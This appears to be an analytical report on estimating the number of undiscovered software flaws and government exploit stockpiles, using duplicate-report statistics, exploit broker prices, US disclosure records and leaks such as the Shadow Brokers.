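Suppose one finder has found 100 flaws, another has found 80, and 20 of these are shared. The second finder has found a fifth of the first finder's flaws. If it also found a fifth of all flaws, the total is 80 × 5 = 400. Together the finders have found 160, so 240 remain. With only 20 shared flaws, the 95% range for the total is roughly 260 to 510 from chance alone.

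The calculation assumes that the finders work independently, that every flaw is equally easy to find, and that somebody has correctly matched the flaws on the two lists. If the finders divide the files between them, they will find no flaws in common and the formula will give an infinite total. Using the same tool will make their lists overlap more than independent work would, so the total will be too low.

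A maintainer who receives reports from many people can instead use a formula from the statistician Anne Chao. Let f₁ be the number of flaws reported once, f₂ the number reported twice and f₀ the number that nobody has reported. Then

f₀ ≥ f₁² ÷ (2f₂)

To see why, suppose N equally findable flaws each attract λ reports on average, independently and at random. The expected numbers are f₀ = Ne^(−λ), f₁ = λNe^(−λ) and f₂ = ½λ²Ne^(−λ). Putting f₁ and f₂ into the formula gives Ne^(−λ), which equals f₀. When some flaws are harder to find than others, more remain unseen than the formula gives, so its result is a minimum.

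Suppose a project has 90 reported flaws: 60 reported once, 24 twice and 6 more often. A third of them were reported more than once, the same share as in Samba. Chao's formula gives at least 60² ÷ 48 = 75 further flaws, so reporters have missed at least 45% of the total. A project can therefore receive many duplicate reports and still have nearly as many flaws left to find as people have already reported.

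False duplicates make the estimate of unseen flaws much too low. If 12 of the 24 pairs were each one person's report submitted twice, the true counts would be 72 flaws reported once and 12 reported twice. The minimum would then be 216 unseen flaws instead of 75.

### When some flaws are much harder to find

Unequal difficulty is the most serious problem for these estimates. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws, each of which a finder has an 80% chance of finding, and 900 hard ones with a 2% chance each. Two independent finders would get these results on average:

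| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Each finder's total | 80 | 18 | 98 |
| Shared flaws | 64 | 0.36 | 64.36 |

The Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is 98 × 98 ÷ 64.36, or about 149. Together the finders know of about 132 flaws, so an evaluator would conclude that only 17 or 18 remain undiscovered, when the true number is 868. The finders discover mostly the same flaws because most of the flaws on both lists are easy to find.

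In principle, the evaluator could estimate the number of easy and hard flaws separately. For the easy flaws, the estimate is 80 × 80 ÷ 64 = 100, which is correct. But about 70% of the time the finders share no hard flaws, so the evaluator can't calculate an estimate for them. If they share one, the estimate is 18 × 18 ÷ 1 = 324. The evaluator would also have to know in advance which flaws were hard.

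Real flaws also differ in difficulty. Simecek and colleagues model the log-odds that a scanner finds a flaw as a baseline plus the scanner's strength minus the flaw's difficulty. In this model, flaws that are hard for one scanner are hard for all. The 11 flaws that every scanner missed fit this pattern, and nine of them were in C. Overlap among scanners on JavaScript flaws would therefore be a poor guide to how many flaws remain in an operating system written in C.

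More finders improve the estimate if they have some chance of finding the hard flaws. Ten finders with the chances in the example would find practically all the easy flaws and about 165 hard ones, roughly 150 of them once and 14 twice. Chao's formula, multiplied by 9/10 to correct for the small number of finders, then gives the true number of unseen flaws, about 735. But if the program also contained 1,000 flaws that none of the ten could ever find, their reports would be the same and the estimate would still be about 735.

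Disclosure records also suggest that many flaws remain. Lbath and colleagues found no sign that the supply was running out. Monthly CVE records were still rising in October, and severe flaws at least ten years old were surfacing 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. A search by one strong model can miss many flaws. Stenberg (2026) noted in *curl up 2026 summary* that Mythos Preview found only one flaw in curl. By October, the project had 22 flaws waiting for release, though some may have been in newer code.

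### When duplicates reveal attackers' flaws

Suppose ten unconnected groups scan a program with a publicly available model, and four of them report the same flaw. An attacker who runs a similar scan has roughly a 40% chance of finding it. If five attackers do so independently, there is a 92% chance that at least one finds it. But if the four reports came from 1,000 scans, each attacker's chance would be only 0.4%, and the chance that at least one of the five finds it would be about 2%.

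Maintainers usually see the reports but not the scans that found nothing, so they can't tell these cases apart, though how quickly reports arrive gives some indication. If several strangers report a flaw within days of a model's release, finding it probably takes little effort. A second report after a year of heavy scanning is much weaker evidence that the flaw is easy to find.

Overlap among defenders predicts overlap with attackers only if attackers have access to an equally good tool. When partners in Project Glasswing found the same flaw with Mythos Preview in April, criminals without that model may have been unable to find it. Any such protection was temporary, because open-weight models trail closed ones by only months. A duplicate found with an open-weight model is better evidence of what attackers can find, because they can run the same model.

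Even then, the duplicates show which part of an attacker's stockpile is about to disappear. Suppose an attacker has 40 easy flaws and 60 hard ones, and honest finders report 80% of the easy flaws and 2% of the hard ones each year. The attacker loses 33 of the 100 flaws in the first year. About 59 of the remaining 67 are hard, so the attacker loses only 11% of the remaining flaws in the second year. An evaluator who applied the 33% rate to the whole stockpile every year would greatly underestimate how long the remaining flaws last.

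Attackers can also practice strategic concealment by choosing which of the flaws they find to use and which to save. A group could scan the same software with public models, use the flaws that the models also find before those flaws are patched, and save the rest. Its saved exploits would then overlap very little with honest reports, even if its original finds overlapped heavily.

Other groups may always have searched differently. An intelligence agency might have a private model, stolen source code, or specialists in equipment that honest finders rarely examine. Like the 1,000 flaws that none of the ten finders could find, flaws that only such methods uncover add nothing to the duplicate count, so no formula based on that count can estimate them. An evaluator needs evidence from the attackers' side, such as what buyers pay for exploits or what a leaked stockpile contains.

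## What exploit prices reveal about supply

If AI lets attackers produce many more exploits and nothing else changes, the price of an exploit should fall. Unlike duplicate reports, prices come from the attackers' side, so they could reflect flaws that honest finders never discover. But prices also change for reasons unrelated to supply, and most published prices are advertisements.

### Who buys exploits

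Police and intelligence agencies buy exploits to get into phones and computers. Some buy directly from researchers, while others go through brokers, who resell exploits, or spyware vendors, who build them into a finished product. Criminals trade exploits on forums. Software makers also pay, through bug bounties, but *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) points out that a bounty rewards a report that helps the software maker act, while offensive buyers pay for exclusive, working access.

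*Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (2022) observes that competition lowers prices in criminal markets when several sellers offer similar products. Pesoli and colleagues list scarcity as one of five influences on price. The others are the exploit's usefulness to the buyer, exclusivity and other operational demands, legal risk, and the availability of substitutes, such as stolen passwords that give access to the same network.

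Different buyers can offer very different prices for the same exploit. In a case the researcher Charlie Miller described in 2007, one US agency offered $10,000 for a Linux exploit. Another offered $80,000 if it worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition.

### Sales, offers and asking prices

The Linux prices appear in *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which lists about 150 prices that AI research agents helped compile and grades each one by the strength of its evidence. It contains some errors, so evaluators should check important figures against the original documents.

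| Evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Court-confirmed sale | $1.3 million received for eight exploit components | Few cases, often public only years later |
| Leaked contract | $45,000 for a Flash exploit in 2013 | Covers one buyer's dealings |
| Official budget | $25.1 million for the NSA to buy vulnerabilities in 2013 | Gives neither the price nor the number bought |
| Broker's offer | Up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit in 2024 | Perhaps nobody received it |
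| Forum asking price | $100,000 on average for running code remotely, 2023–24 | Many listings are scams |

The NSA budget is an actual figure, but the number of exploits it could have bought is an estimate that depends on their price. The compilation assumes $40,000 to $250,000 per exploit and concludes that the budget could have bought 100 to 600 a year.

The forum figure comes from the security company Kaspersky, which found 547 listings to buy or sell exploits between January 2023 and September 2024, according to EngineerIT's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities*. Forum listings are still somewhat useful as evidence, because *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017), a study of one criminal market, found a strong correlation between trade in an exploit and its use in attacks. But the most valuable sales probably take place in private,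 so a drop in listings may only mean that sellers have moved to private channels.

### The Williams case

Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a unit of the defense contractor L3Harris that builds exploits for the United States and its allies. Between April 2022 and August 2025, he stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. The contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and Williams received $1.3 million, according to *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia). The US government sanctioned Operation Zero in February 2026, on the day Williams was sentenced (Baker McKenzie, *US sanctions Russian zero day exploit broker for theft of trade secrets*, 2026).

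In 2023 Operation Zero publicly offered between $200,000 and $20 million for phone exploits. The compilation divides $1.3 million by eight to get about $162,000 per exploit, and treats the 124-fold gap between that figure and the top offer as proof that brokers pay far less than they advertise. But this comparison uses only the top of the range, and prosecutors have not revealed what software Williams's components attacked. The $1.3 million also leaves out later payments promised in the contracts, which were worth about $500,000 each on average.

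The individual contracts fit the advertisement much better. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) draws on a court document that describes three of them: about $240,000 in April 2022, $2 million in December 2023 and $500,000 in June 2025. The document describes the $2 million as "consistent with a public bug bounty" the broker advertised in September 2023. An advertised price can therefore be close to what a broker agrees to pay, even if the seller never collects all of it.

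Williams told investigators that two of the tools alone were worth about $35 million to Trenchant, their owner. Prosecutors sought that amount, but the court ordered him to pay $10 million on top of $1.3 million already agreed, as Zero Day later reported. A company that can sell the same tool to several governments may value it at far more than a thief gets from one broker.

The theft also increased Operation Zero's supply without anyone finding a new vulnerability. Williams later recognized some of the code being used by a South Korean broker, so a single discovery may have led to several sales. An evaluator who counted each sale as a new exploit would overestimate supply.

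### What brokers advertise

*Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers*, a 2022 study by Dellago, Simpson and Woods, found that brokers' published maximum prices rose by about 44% a year, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*. At that rate, prices would double roughly every two years. The study tracked offers, so it can't show whether actual payments rose as fast.

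According to the compilation, the study also found that brokers pay 30% to 70% of their advertised maximums. The compilation uses the Williams case as an example, but by its own calculation Williams received less than 1% of the maximum. If the usual discount is this uncertain, an evaluator can't estimate a sale price by multiplying an offer by a standard fraction.

The lists are also slow to change. In May 2026, Pesoli and colleagues still used the 2024 prices of Crowdfense, a broker in Dubai, as their benchmark. Those prices were $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits, up to $5 million for Android and up to $3 million for Chrome. The compilation has no Crowdfense list between 2019 and 2024, so an unchanged list in 2026 is weak evidence that the market is stable.

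Operation Zero apparently lowered its top price from $20 million to $2.5 million in August 2025. The original figure may have been mostly publicity, so the cut is weak evidence of an early AI effect. The compilation cites a TechCrunch article for the cut, but the article's headline is about a new company offering $20 million for phone exploits.

Prices also differ greatly between kinds of software. Trend Micro's *How State Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* argues that exploits for edge devices, such as the firewalls between a company's network and the internet, are cheap for the access they provide. Plentiful supply could explain this. However, Trend Micro has an interest in the market because it runs a program that buys vulnerabilities from researchers.

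### Why price is not supply

Suppose an exploit is worth v to its buyer for each year that it works. The buyer discounts future gains at a rate r, and exploits stop working at a yearly rate h. After t years, the chance that the exploit still works is e^(−ht), and a dollar received then is worth e^(−rt) today. Adding up the value over all future years gives

value = v ÷ (r + h)

If r is 0.1 and h is 0.15, which is close to the rate at which outsiders found the exploits in RAND's study, the exploit is worth 4v. If defenders use AI to find the same flaws sooner and h rises to 0.5, the exploit is worth about 1.7v. The price falls by 58% even though sellers have found no more exploits than before.

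A larger supply lowers the price through v, because another exploit adds less to what a buyer can already do. The two causes can have the same effect on price, as these invented figures show:

| Situation | Yearly value v | Loss rate h | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $250,000 | 0.15 | $1,000,000 |
| Defenders find flaws sooner | $250,000 | 0.5 | $417,000 |
| Sellers offer many more exploits | $104,000 | 0.15 | $416,000 |
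| Defenders find flaws sooner and demand rises | $600,000 | 0.5 | $1,000,000 |

In the last row, the price returns to its starting level despite two large changes. Demand can rise because more governments want exploits or because existing buyers want better ones. DeSombre Bernsen found that US buyers value accuracy, trust and stealth so highly that they may buy too many expensive exploits. A falling price for ordinary exploits might not affect what these buyers pay.

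Stronger device defenses push prices up, because an attacker may need more flaws and more work to break into the same phone. Google Cloud notes that vendors' improvements have made exploitation harder, particularly in browsers and phones. These improvements can hide a gain from AI. Suppose an exploit for a certain phone cost $5 million last year and costs $6 million now, but would have cost $8 million without AI. In that case, AI has cut the price by a quarter, even though the recorded price has risen.

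Exclusivity also affects price, because a seller who can sell the same exploit to others can accept less from each buyer. In one 2024 forum listing, the seller of an exploit for Fortinet's network software asked 0.5 bitcoin for a copy and 1 bitcoin for exclusive rights. If AI helps rivals find the same flaw, exclusivity becomes harder to guarantee, and the price of exclusive rights should fall towards the price of a copy.

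### Building a usable index

A price index should follow the same type of exploit for the same target, under the same terms. The closest example among confirmed sales comes from the leaked files of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company. It bought three exploits for the Flash browser plug-in from one Russian researcher, all without exclusive rights, for $45,000 in 2013, $40,000 in 2014 and $39,000 in 2015. If the 2013 price is 100, the index falls to 89 and then 87. But these are only three sales between the same buyer and seller, so the decline could be a discount for a regular customer.

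The payment terms also changed. Hacking Team paid half of the first price upfront and 60% of the third, which made the later contract slightly safer for the seller. An evaluator should record such terms because a buyer who fears losing an exploit sooner may pay less upfront without lowering the total price.

Offers need an index of their own. Crowdfense's lists from 2019 and 2024 have five roughly comparable categories:

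| Target | Maximum offer in 2019 | Maximum offer in 2024 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | $3 million | $7 million | 2.3 |
| Android | $3 million | $5 million | 1.7 |
| Chrome | $1.5 million | $3 million | 2.0 |
| Safari | $0.5 million | $3.5 million | 7.0 |
| Messaging apps | $1.5 million | $5 million | 3.3 |

The geometric mean of the five ratios is 2.8, or growth of about 23% a year. Without Safari it is 2.3, or 18% a year, so one category accounts for much of the rise. The matches are also imperfect. For example, the 2019 phone offers required an exploit that works without a click from the victim and survives a restart, while the 2024 entries refer only to a zero-day.

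Combining prices from different sources can create a false trend. The compilation's browser series starts with a press estimate of $80,000 to $200,000 in 2012 and continues with an $80,000 offer from the broker Zerodium in 2015. The apparent drop may come entirely from the change of source.

Sales volumes would make the price index much more informative. Suppose buyers spend $25 million a year and the average price falls from $100,000 to $50,000. If spending stays the same, purchases double from 250 to 500, which suggests that supply has grown. If spending falls to $10 million, buyers purchase only 200, and weaker demand is a better explanation. But like a rise in attacks, a rise in sales may only mean that holders are hurrying to profit from old exploits.

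Rental prices could help separate supply from the loss rate. If a buyer pays only while an exploit works, the seller bears the risk of losing it, so a higher loss rate h doesn't reduce the yearly rent the buyer is willing to pay. Dividing the purchase price by the yearly rent gives 1 ÷ (r + h). In the earlier table, this ratio falls from 4 to 1.7 when defenders find flaws sooner but stays at 4 when sellers offer more exploits. Later payments often cover maintenance as well, and the evaluator would have to subtract its cost. Williams, for example, agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

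### Exploits that never reach the market

No price index includes exploits attackers make for themselves. This is the largest gap in the evidence, and AI is likely to widen it. Suppose an agency buys 40 exploits a year, then starts using AI to make 100 of its own each year and buys only 10. Its yearly supply rises from 40 to 110, but it buys 30 fewer on the market. Prices may also fall because a large customer is buying less, and an evaluator could mistake this for a decline in demand for hacking.

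The average price can also rise when exploits become easier to obtain. Suppose a market sells 90 simple exploits at $50,000 each and 10 complex ones at $2 million each, for an average of $245,000. If buyers begin making the simple ones themselves, only the complex ones are still sold, and the average rises to $2 million. An index that tracks each type separately avoids this error, but it still leaves out the exploits made in-house.

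Some states already appear to develop exploits themselves instead of buying them. The compilation found no confirmed exploit purchase by Iran or North Korea. According to Microsoft and Google, a North Korean group that combined a Chrome flaw and a Windows flaw in 2024 developed that combination itself. Prices therefore provide the least information about capable attackers who can run their own models, and who may gain the most from AI.

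### Two readings of 2026

Some companies argue that exploits are becoming cheap. Forkast describes a July 2026 report by Quantro Security in which AI agents produced working proofs that a flaw was exploitable, at a median computing cost of $2.83. The flaws were already public, so this figure excludes the cost of finding a new one. Pixee's *A $500K Exploit, Found for $25. Then Weaponized in 72 Hours* (2026) reports that AI found a serious WordPress flaw for about $25. The vendor patched it, so the $500,000 in the title appears to be an estimate of the exploit's value, not a price anyone paid. In 2019 Zerodium's top offer for that kind of exploit was $100,000. Quantro and Pixee are both security vendors, so they benefit commercially from fear of cheap attacks.

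Others expect scarce exploits to keep their price. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that better tools expose flaws that were previously out of reach, and that the price of whatever remains hard to find rises. AISLE sells AI vulnerability discovery, so it benefits if customers believe that discovery is still a specialized skill. Pesoli and colleagues, who also work for security companies, argue that cheaper discovery does not lower the price of an exploit chain, which combines several flaws and has to work reliably and quietly against a real target.

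Their cost model shows how finding candidate flaws can become cheap while finding exploitable ones stays expensive. It adds the costs of generating candidates, checking them and assessing whether the genuine ones are exploitable, then divides the total by the number of exploitable flaws. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 candidates cost $25 each to generate and $200 each to check. If 200 are genuine and each costs $1,000 to assess, the total is $425,000. If 10 prove exploitable, each has cost $42,500. Generating the candidates for free would lower this only to $40,000.

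But AI can now do much of the checking and assessment too. If it cut those costs by 90%, each exploitable flaw would cost $6,500. Pesoli and colleagues also wrote in May 2026, before AISI supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities. Their argument that chains will remain scarce may already be weaker than when they made it.

The two sides are mostly pricing different things. Proofs for public flaws can cost a few dollars, while a secret exploit chain for a new phone still sells for millions. Comparing confirmed sales of such chains before and after the 2026 models would show whether AI had lowered their price, but sales usually take years to become public. Williams's first sale, in 2022, became public in 2025. The FBI paid $900,000 to unlock a terrorist's iPhone in 2016, and the seller, Azimuth Security, was identified only in 2021.

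## What government disclosure records and leaks reveal

Governments collect exploits but also report some of the flaws they find. The United States has published one yearly count of these disclosures. An evaluator can use it to roughly estimate how many flaws the government kept, and leaks of stolen tools occasionally help check such estimates.

### How the US process works

The US government created its Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2010 and acknowledged it only in 2014, according to Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The current rules come from a revised charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), and apply to newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known. A flaw counts as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it.

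| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | An agency describes the flaw and recommends disclosing or restricting it | As soon as practicable |
| Notification | The NSA, acting as secretariat, alerts the other agencies | One business day |
| Claims | Agencies with a stake agree or disagree | Five business days |
| Discussion | Experts from the agencies that disagree look for a consensus | Seven business days |
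| Decision | A board drawn from ten departments and agencies decides, by vote if necessary | Monthly meetings, or sooner if urgent |
| Disclosure | The submitting agency tells the vendor | Seven business days where possible |

An agency that disputes the board's decision can appeal through the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. The board can also choose an option between disclosure and secrecy, such as limiting how agencies use the flaw or warning allies about it in confidence.

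The charter favors disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The board considers how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for operations and whether agencies could get the same result another way. It also considers possible harm to relations with industry and other countries.

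One of the board's criteria for deciding whether to disclose a flaw is how likely hostile actors are to discover it themselves. If AI makes discovery more likely, the board has more reason to disclose, so the share of flaws it keeps secret could fall even as agencies find more. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an old disclosure rate still applies.

The board reviews each restricted flaw every year until the government discloses the flaw, it becomes public, or something else removes the danger. If an agency discovers that someone is exploiting a restricted flaw, discussions must begin by the next business day.

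The board never reviews some flaws because the charter allows exclusions for agreements with partners and for sensitive operations. The details are classified, but Zetter reports that the exclusions cover flaws bought under non-disclosure agreements or obtained from foreign governments under similar terms. Agencies report excluded flaws to the board's chair, and the other members learn only how many there are. The process also leaves out flaws found through security research or incident response that an agency already intends to disclose quickly.

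Agencies have not always followed the rules. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, told Zetter that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing the software flaws it held, and only internally. *To Disclose, or Not to Disclose, That Is the Question* (Polley, 2022) found that no executive order or similar instrument made the charter enforceable.

### Britain and China

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published an outline of its own equities process in 2018. The process also defaults to disclosure and includes reviews of decisions to keep a flaw secret. The head of GCHQ's defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre, chairs its oversight committee. The outline doesn't include a count of flaws reviewed or kept. The process exempts flaws that a partner country has already reviewed and shared, so combined British and American counts would not cover every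 flaw the two governments hold.

Since September 2021, China has required companies that sell network products there to report flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. The rule informs the government of flaws that others have found, unlike the American and British processes, which are for deciding what to do with flaws the government already knows about.

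AI used by Chinese defenders can therefore also increase the number of unpatched flaws the state knows about. Suppose companies report 1,000 flaws a year and take three months to patch each one. At any moment the ministry would know of about 250 unpatched flaws. If AI doubled the reports and patching took just as long, the ministry would know of about 500 without having run a model itself. Vendors would already be working on patches, so most of these flaws would be short-lived and more useful for quick attacks than for a long-term stockpile.

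### The count for fiscal 2023

*Title 50* of the U.S. Code requires the Director of National Intelligence to send Congress a classified report each year. The report must give the number of flaws submitted for review, the number disclosed and the number excluded, by category. A public appendix must give the number disclosed and how many of those are known to have been patched.

Polley's interviews confirmed in 2022 that the government was not producing the unclassified reports. Senator Ron Wyden published the first of these reports to appear, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, as the Biden administration was ending. The government disclosed 39 flaws in the period it covers, October 2022 to September 2023. Of these, 29 were initial submissions and 10 were reconsiderations, which the board had kept secret in an earlier year.

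The appendix gives no figure for patches because the intelligence agencies don't collect one, even though the charter requires an agency that discloses a flaw to follow up so that the board can judge the vendor's response. No count for a later year appears to be public, although reporting is required every year. The one available figure therefore predates AI models that could find serious flaws in large numbers, and it could serve as a baseline if later figures are released.

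### From disclosures to a stockpile

To estimate how many flaws the government kept, an evaluator needs to know what share of reviewed flaws it disclosed. The only official figure comes from the NSA, which said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the vulnerabilities in products that had gone through its internal review and were made or used in the United States. The rest included flaws that vendors fixed before the NSA notified them, so the share it deliberately kept was below 9%.

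If the 91% disclosure rate applied to first reviews in fiscal 2023, the 29 disclosures came from about 32 reviews, and the government kept 3 flaws. If it disclosed half, it kept 29. Multiplying the number kept that year by RAND's average life of 6.9 years gives a stock of about 20 flaws in the first case and 200 in the second.

A 2016 estimate falls within this range. Fortune's *Data Sheet Saturday August 20 2016* (2016) describes a talk by an academic who concluded from interviews, public documents and budgets that the NSA's stockpile probably contained dozens of flaws. Most of the audience had guessed hundreds. The academic's estimate isn't fully independent if the public documents included the NSA's own statements.

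The 91% figure is a weak basis for the lower estimate. It describes one agency's internal review, including years when the interagency process barely functioned, whereas the 29 disclosures came from all the participating agencies. Chaouki Bekrar, founder of the exploit broker Zerodium, objected that the NSA had not revealed how serious the disclosed and withheld flaws were. Nextgov's *NSA chief says agency discloses '91 percent' of zero day bugs* (2015) quotes him arguing that reporting flaws nobody can exploit is an easy way to improve the statistics. The EFF, a digital rights group that sued for documents about the process, also wrote that the claim probably needed caveats.

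The figure also doesn't show when the NSA disclosed each flaw. A news story carried by the Lincoln Daily News in November 2015 warned that the claim might mislead because the NSA often used flaws for its own operations before disclosing them. A flaw that the agency exploited for four years and then reported would still count as disclosed.

### What reconsiderations change

The 10 reconsidered flaws provide a check on the estimate of 20. The government disclosed them in 2023, so it must have kept them in earlier years. If it discloses 10 old flaws in a typical year, it must also keep at least 10 new ones, or its stock will run out. Keeping 10 and disclosing 29 would mean disclosing 74% at first review, well below 91%.

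The formula for the stock also has to change, because flaws now leave it in two ways. Outsiders find some, and the government discloses others itself. If the stock is steady,

stock = (flaws kept each year − flaws disclosed later each year) × average life

Here the average life is RAND's 6.9 years, which covers only discovery by outsiders.

| Kept each year | Stock if none are disclosed later | Stock if 10 a year are disclosed later |
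|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | Runs out |
| 20 | 138 | 69 |
| 29 | 200 | 131 |

The low estimate could still be right if 2023 was unusual, for example because the board might have cleared out old flaws that agencies no longer needed. A government that started the year with 20 flaws, kept 3 more, disclosed 10 and lost about 3 to outside discovery would end it with about 10. It could not keep disclosing 10 a year for long. Counts from two or three further years would show whether 10 disclosures was typical.

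Zetter points out that if the government reconsidered and disclosed the 10 flaws because someone else had begun exploiting them, the number would help measure how often other groups find flaws it had kept secret. This would fill a gap in the 2017 rediscovery studies, which missed finders who stayed quiet. But the government might equally have disclosed the flaws because its targets had stopped using the software.

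### What exclusions change

The calculation covers only reviewed flaws, and there could be more excluded ones. If agencies bought 50 flaws a year under non-disclosure agreements and kept them all, these would add 345 to the stock, assuming a life of 6.9 years. The range would rise from 20 to 200 flaws to 365 to 545, but the published count would still be 39.

The figure of 50 is invented, but there is evidence that bought exploits matter. BUSBY, whose products governments used, held 66 secret exploits for software that was still maintained. A seller who wants to sell the same exploit to several customers has reason to insist on a non-disclosure agreement, which would keep the flaw out of the review. A single supplier could therefore provide more exploits than the lower estimate of the government's whole stockpile.

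The average life of a flaw is also uncertain. If defenders' use of AI has cut it to 2.3 years, keeping 3 flaws a year would eventually give a stock of 7, and keeping 29 a year would give 67. The range of 20 to 200 is therefore best treated as an illustration of the method. The published count is consistent with a stock of a few dozen reviewed flaws or several hundred flaws of all kinds.

### The Shadow Brokers

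On August 13, 2016, an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released 300 megabytes of NSA attack code. Schneier, in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, thought someone had probably taken the code in 2013 from a staging server, a machine the agency used to disguise where its operations came from. The release included exploits for security equipment made by Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet. Cisco confirmed that one of them targeted a flaw the company had not known about.

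If the theft took place in 2013, at least two parties had the exploit for at least three years before Cisco learned of the flaw. No disclosure record or rediscovery study could have shown this, because they did not report the flaw. The thieves also did not need to discover the flaw themselves, because they stole the exploit.

*The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, a study published at Columbia University, concludes that the NSA almost certainly should have told the three companies. President Obama had made disclosure the default in January 2014. The code was older than that policy, though, and the public evidence doesn't show whether the board ever reviewed the flaws. The leak therefore shows that the NSA kept important flaws, but not what share of reviewed flaws it kept.

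In April 2017, the Shadow Brokers released the Windows exploit EternalBlue. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used it for more than five years. The agency warned Microsoft after learning that the exploit had been stolen, and Microsoft issued a patch a month before the release. In May, the WannaCry malware used EternalBlue to spread to unpatched computers around the world. A yearly count of disclosures would have included the NSA's warning without showing that the agency gave it only after losing control of the exploit.

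It is not unusual for an exploit to stay secret for five years. At the rate outsiders made exploits public in RAND's data, 48% would still not be public after five years, and 65% after three. Both cases fit the estimates from BUSBY's collection, but two exploits are far too few to confirm them.

In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had used a version of an NSA backdoor since March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers leaked it. The group installed the backdoor using its own exploit for a Windows flaw that the NSA also exploited. Symantec suggested that the group had rebuilt the tools after observing an NSA attack.

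This case illustrates how slowly such evidence can emerge. The first public account appeared three years after the first known use, and Symantec could recognize the tools partly because it could compare them with the leaked material. Without the leak, investigators might have recorded the attacks without realizing that two governments were exploiting the same flaw.

### Hacking Team and more recent thefts

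In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of files from the spyware company Hacking Team. The files contained at least three Flash exploits for which no patch existed. Criminals began using the first of them within days. Attacks rose after the leak because more people had the exploits, not because anyone had become better at finding flaws. An evaluator measuring growth in attacks should therefore treat the months after a large leak separately.

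The leak also raised the question of what governments know about each other's exploits. In *Hacking Team, Computer Vulnerabilities, and the NSA*, Schneier considers whether the NSA had broken into the company's network and so knew about some of the vulnerabilities it held. He asks whether any of them went through the equities process. He suggests that the government might have stayed silent because it used the company's software itself, because it was spying on other customers, or because a warning would have revealed the NSA's access. In any of these cases, an agency could know that someone else held a vulnerability without the public record showing it.

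The main recent case is Peter Williams's theft from the defense contractor Trenchant. Because the government has not identified the software the stolen components targeted, an evaluator can't check how many of the flaws other people had already found.

### Why leaks are not a random sample

A thief who breaks into a staging server gets tools for current operations, while exploits saved for a war may be on a better protected network. An insider like Williams takes what will sell, and a group that wants publicity may release its most alarming files and keep the rest. Organizations that protect their exploits well don't appear in the sample. All three leaks involve Western stockpiles, so they provide no direct evidence about what China or Russia holds.

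Leaks also overrepresent long-lived exploits, because an exploit that lasts ten years is more likely to be present when a theft happens than one that lasts a month. If exploits last 6.9 years on average and are equally likely to be lost at any age, those present at a random moment will already be 6.9 years old on average and will last another 6.9 if they stay secret, for a total of 13.8 years. An evaluator who treated that total as typical would overestimate the average life by a factor of two.

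Despite these biases, a leak can test a method of detection. Suppose a future leak contains 40 dated exploits that their owner had used, and catalogs of attacks had already listed 8 of the underlying flaws. The catalogs would have captured 20% of the flaws in that leak. This figure would not apply to all attackers, but it would show that the catalogs had missed most of one real group's activity.

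None of these leaks can be used to measure the effect of recent AI models. The files in the Shadow Brokers' first release probably date from 2013, the Hacking Team files date from 2015, and Williams's thefts ended before Claude Mythos Preview existed. A leak from 2026 would be much more informative if it recorded when the owner found each flaw and whether a model had helped.

### Executive Order 14409

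AI may soon make the older disclosure figures a poor guide to what governments keep. Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argue that the US equities process must change because of the number of flaws AI is finding. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, describes how stockpiles could instead shrink, because defenders who find flaws faster eliminate exploits that governments hold.

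The charter's procedure also suits a small number of flaws, because a board that meets monthly can discuss a few dozen cases a year but not thousands. If agencies start finding flaws as fast as AI companies do, they will have to group cases, automate decisions or let more flaws bypass the process.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, which companies can join voluntarily, in consultation with the NSA, CISA (the main civilian cybersecurity agency) and others. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate scanning, find and confirm flaws, and help distribute patches. The order also provides for a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to the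 most capable models for up to 30 days before their developers release them to other trusted partners.

The order does not mention the equities process or address whether an agency may keep a flaw secret after the clearinghouse receives it. It also sets no deadline for telling vendors. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on disclosure policy, argues that the order establishes how to assess models but not how the flaws they find will reach defenders.

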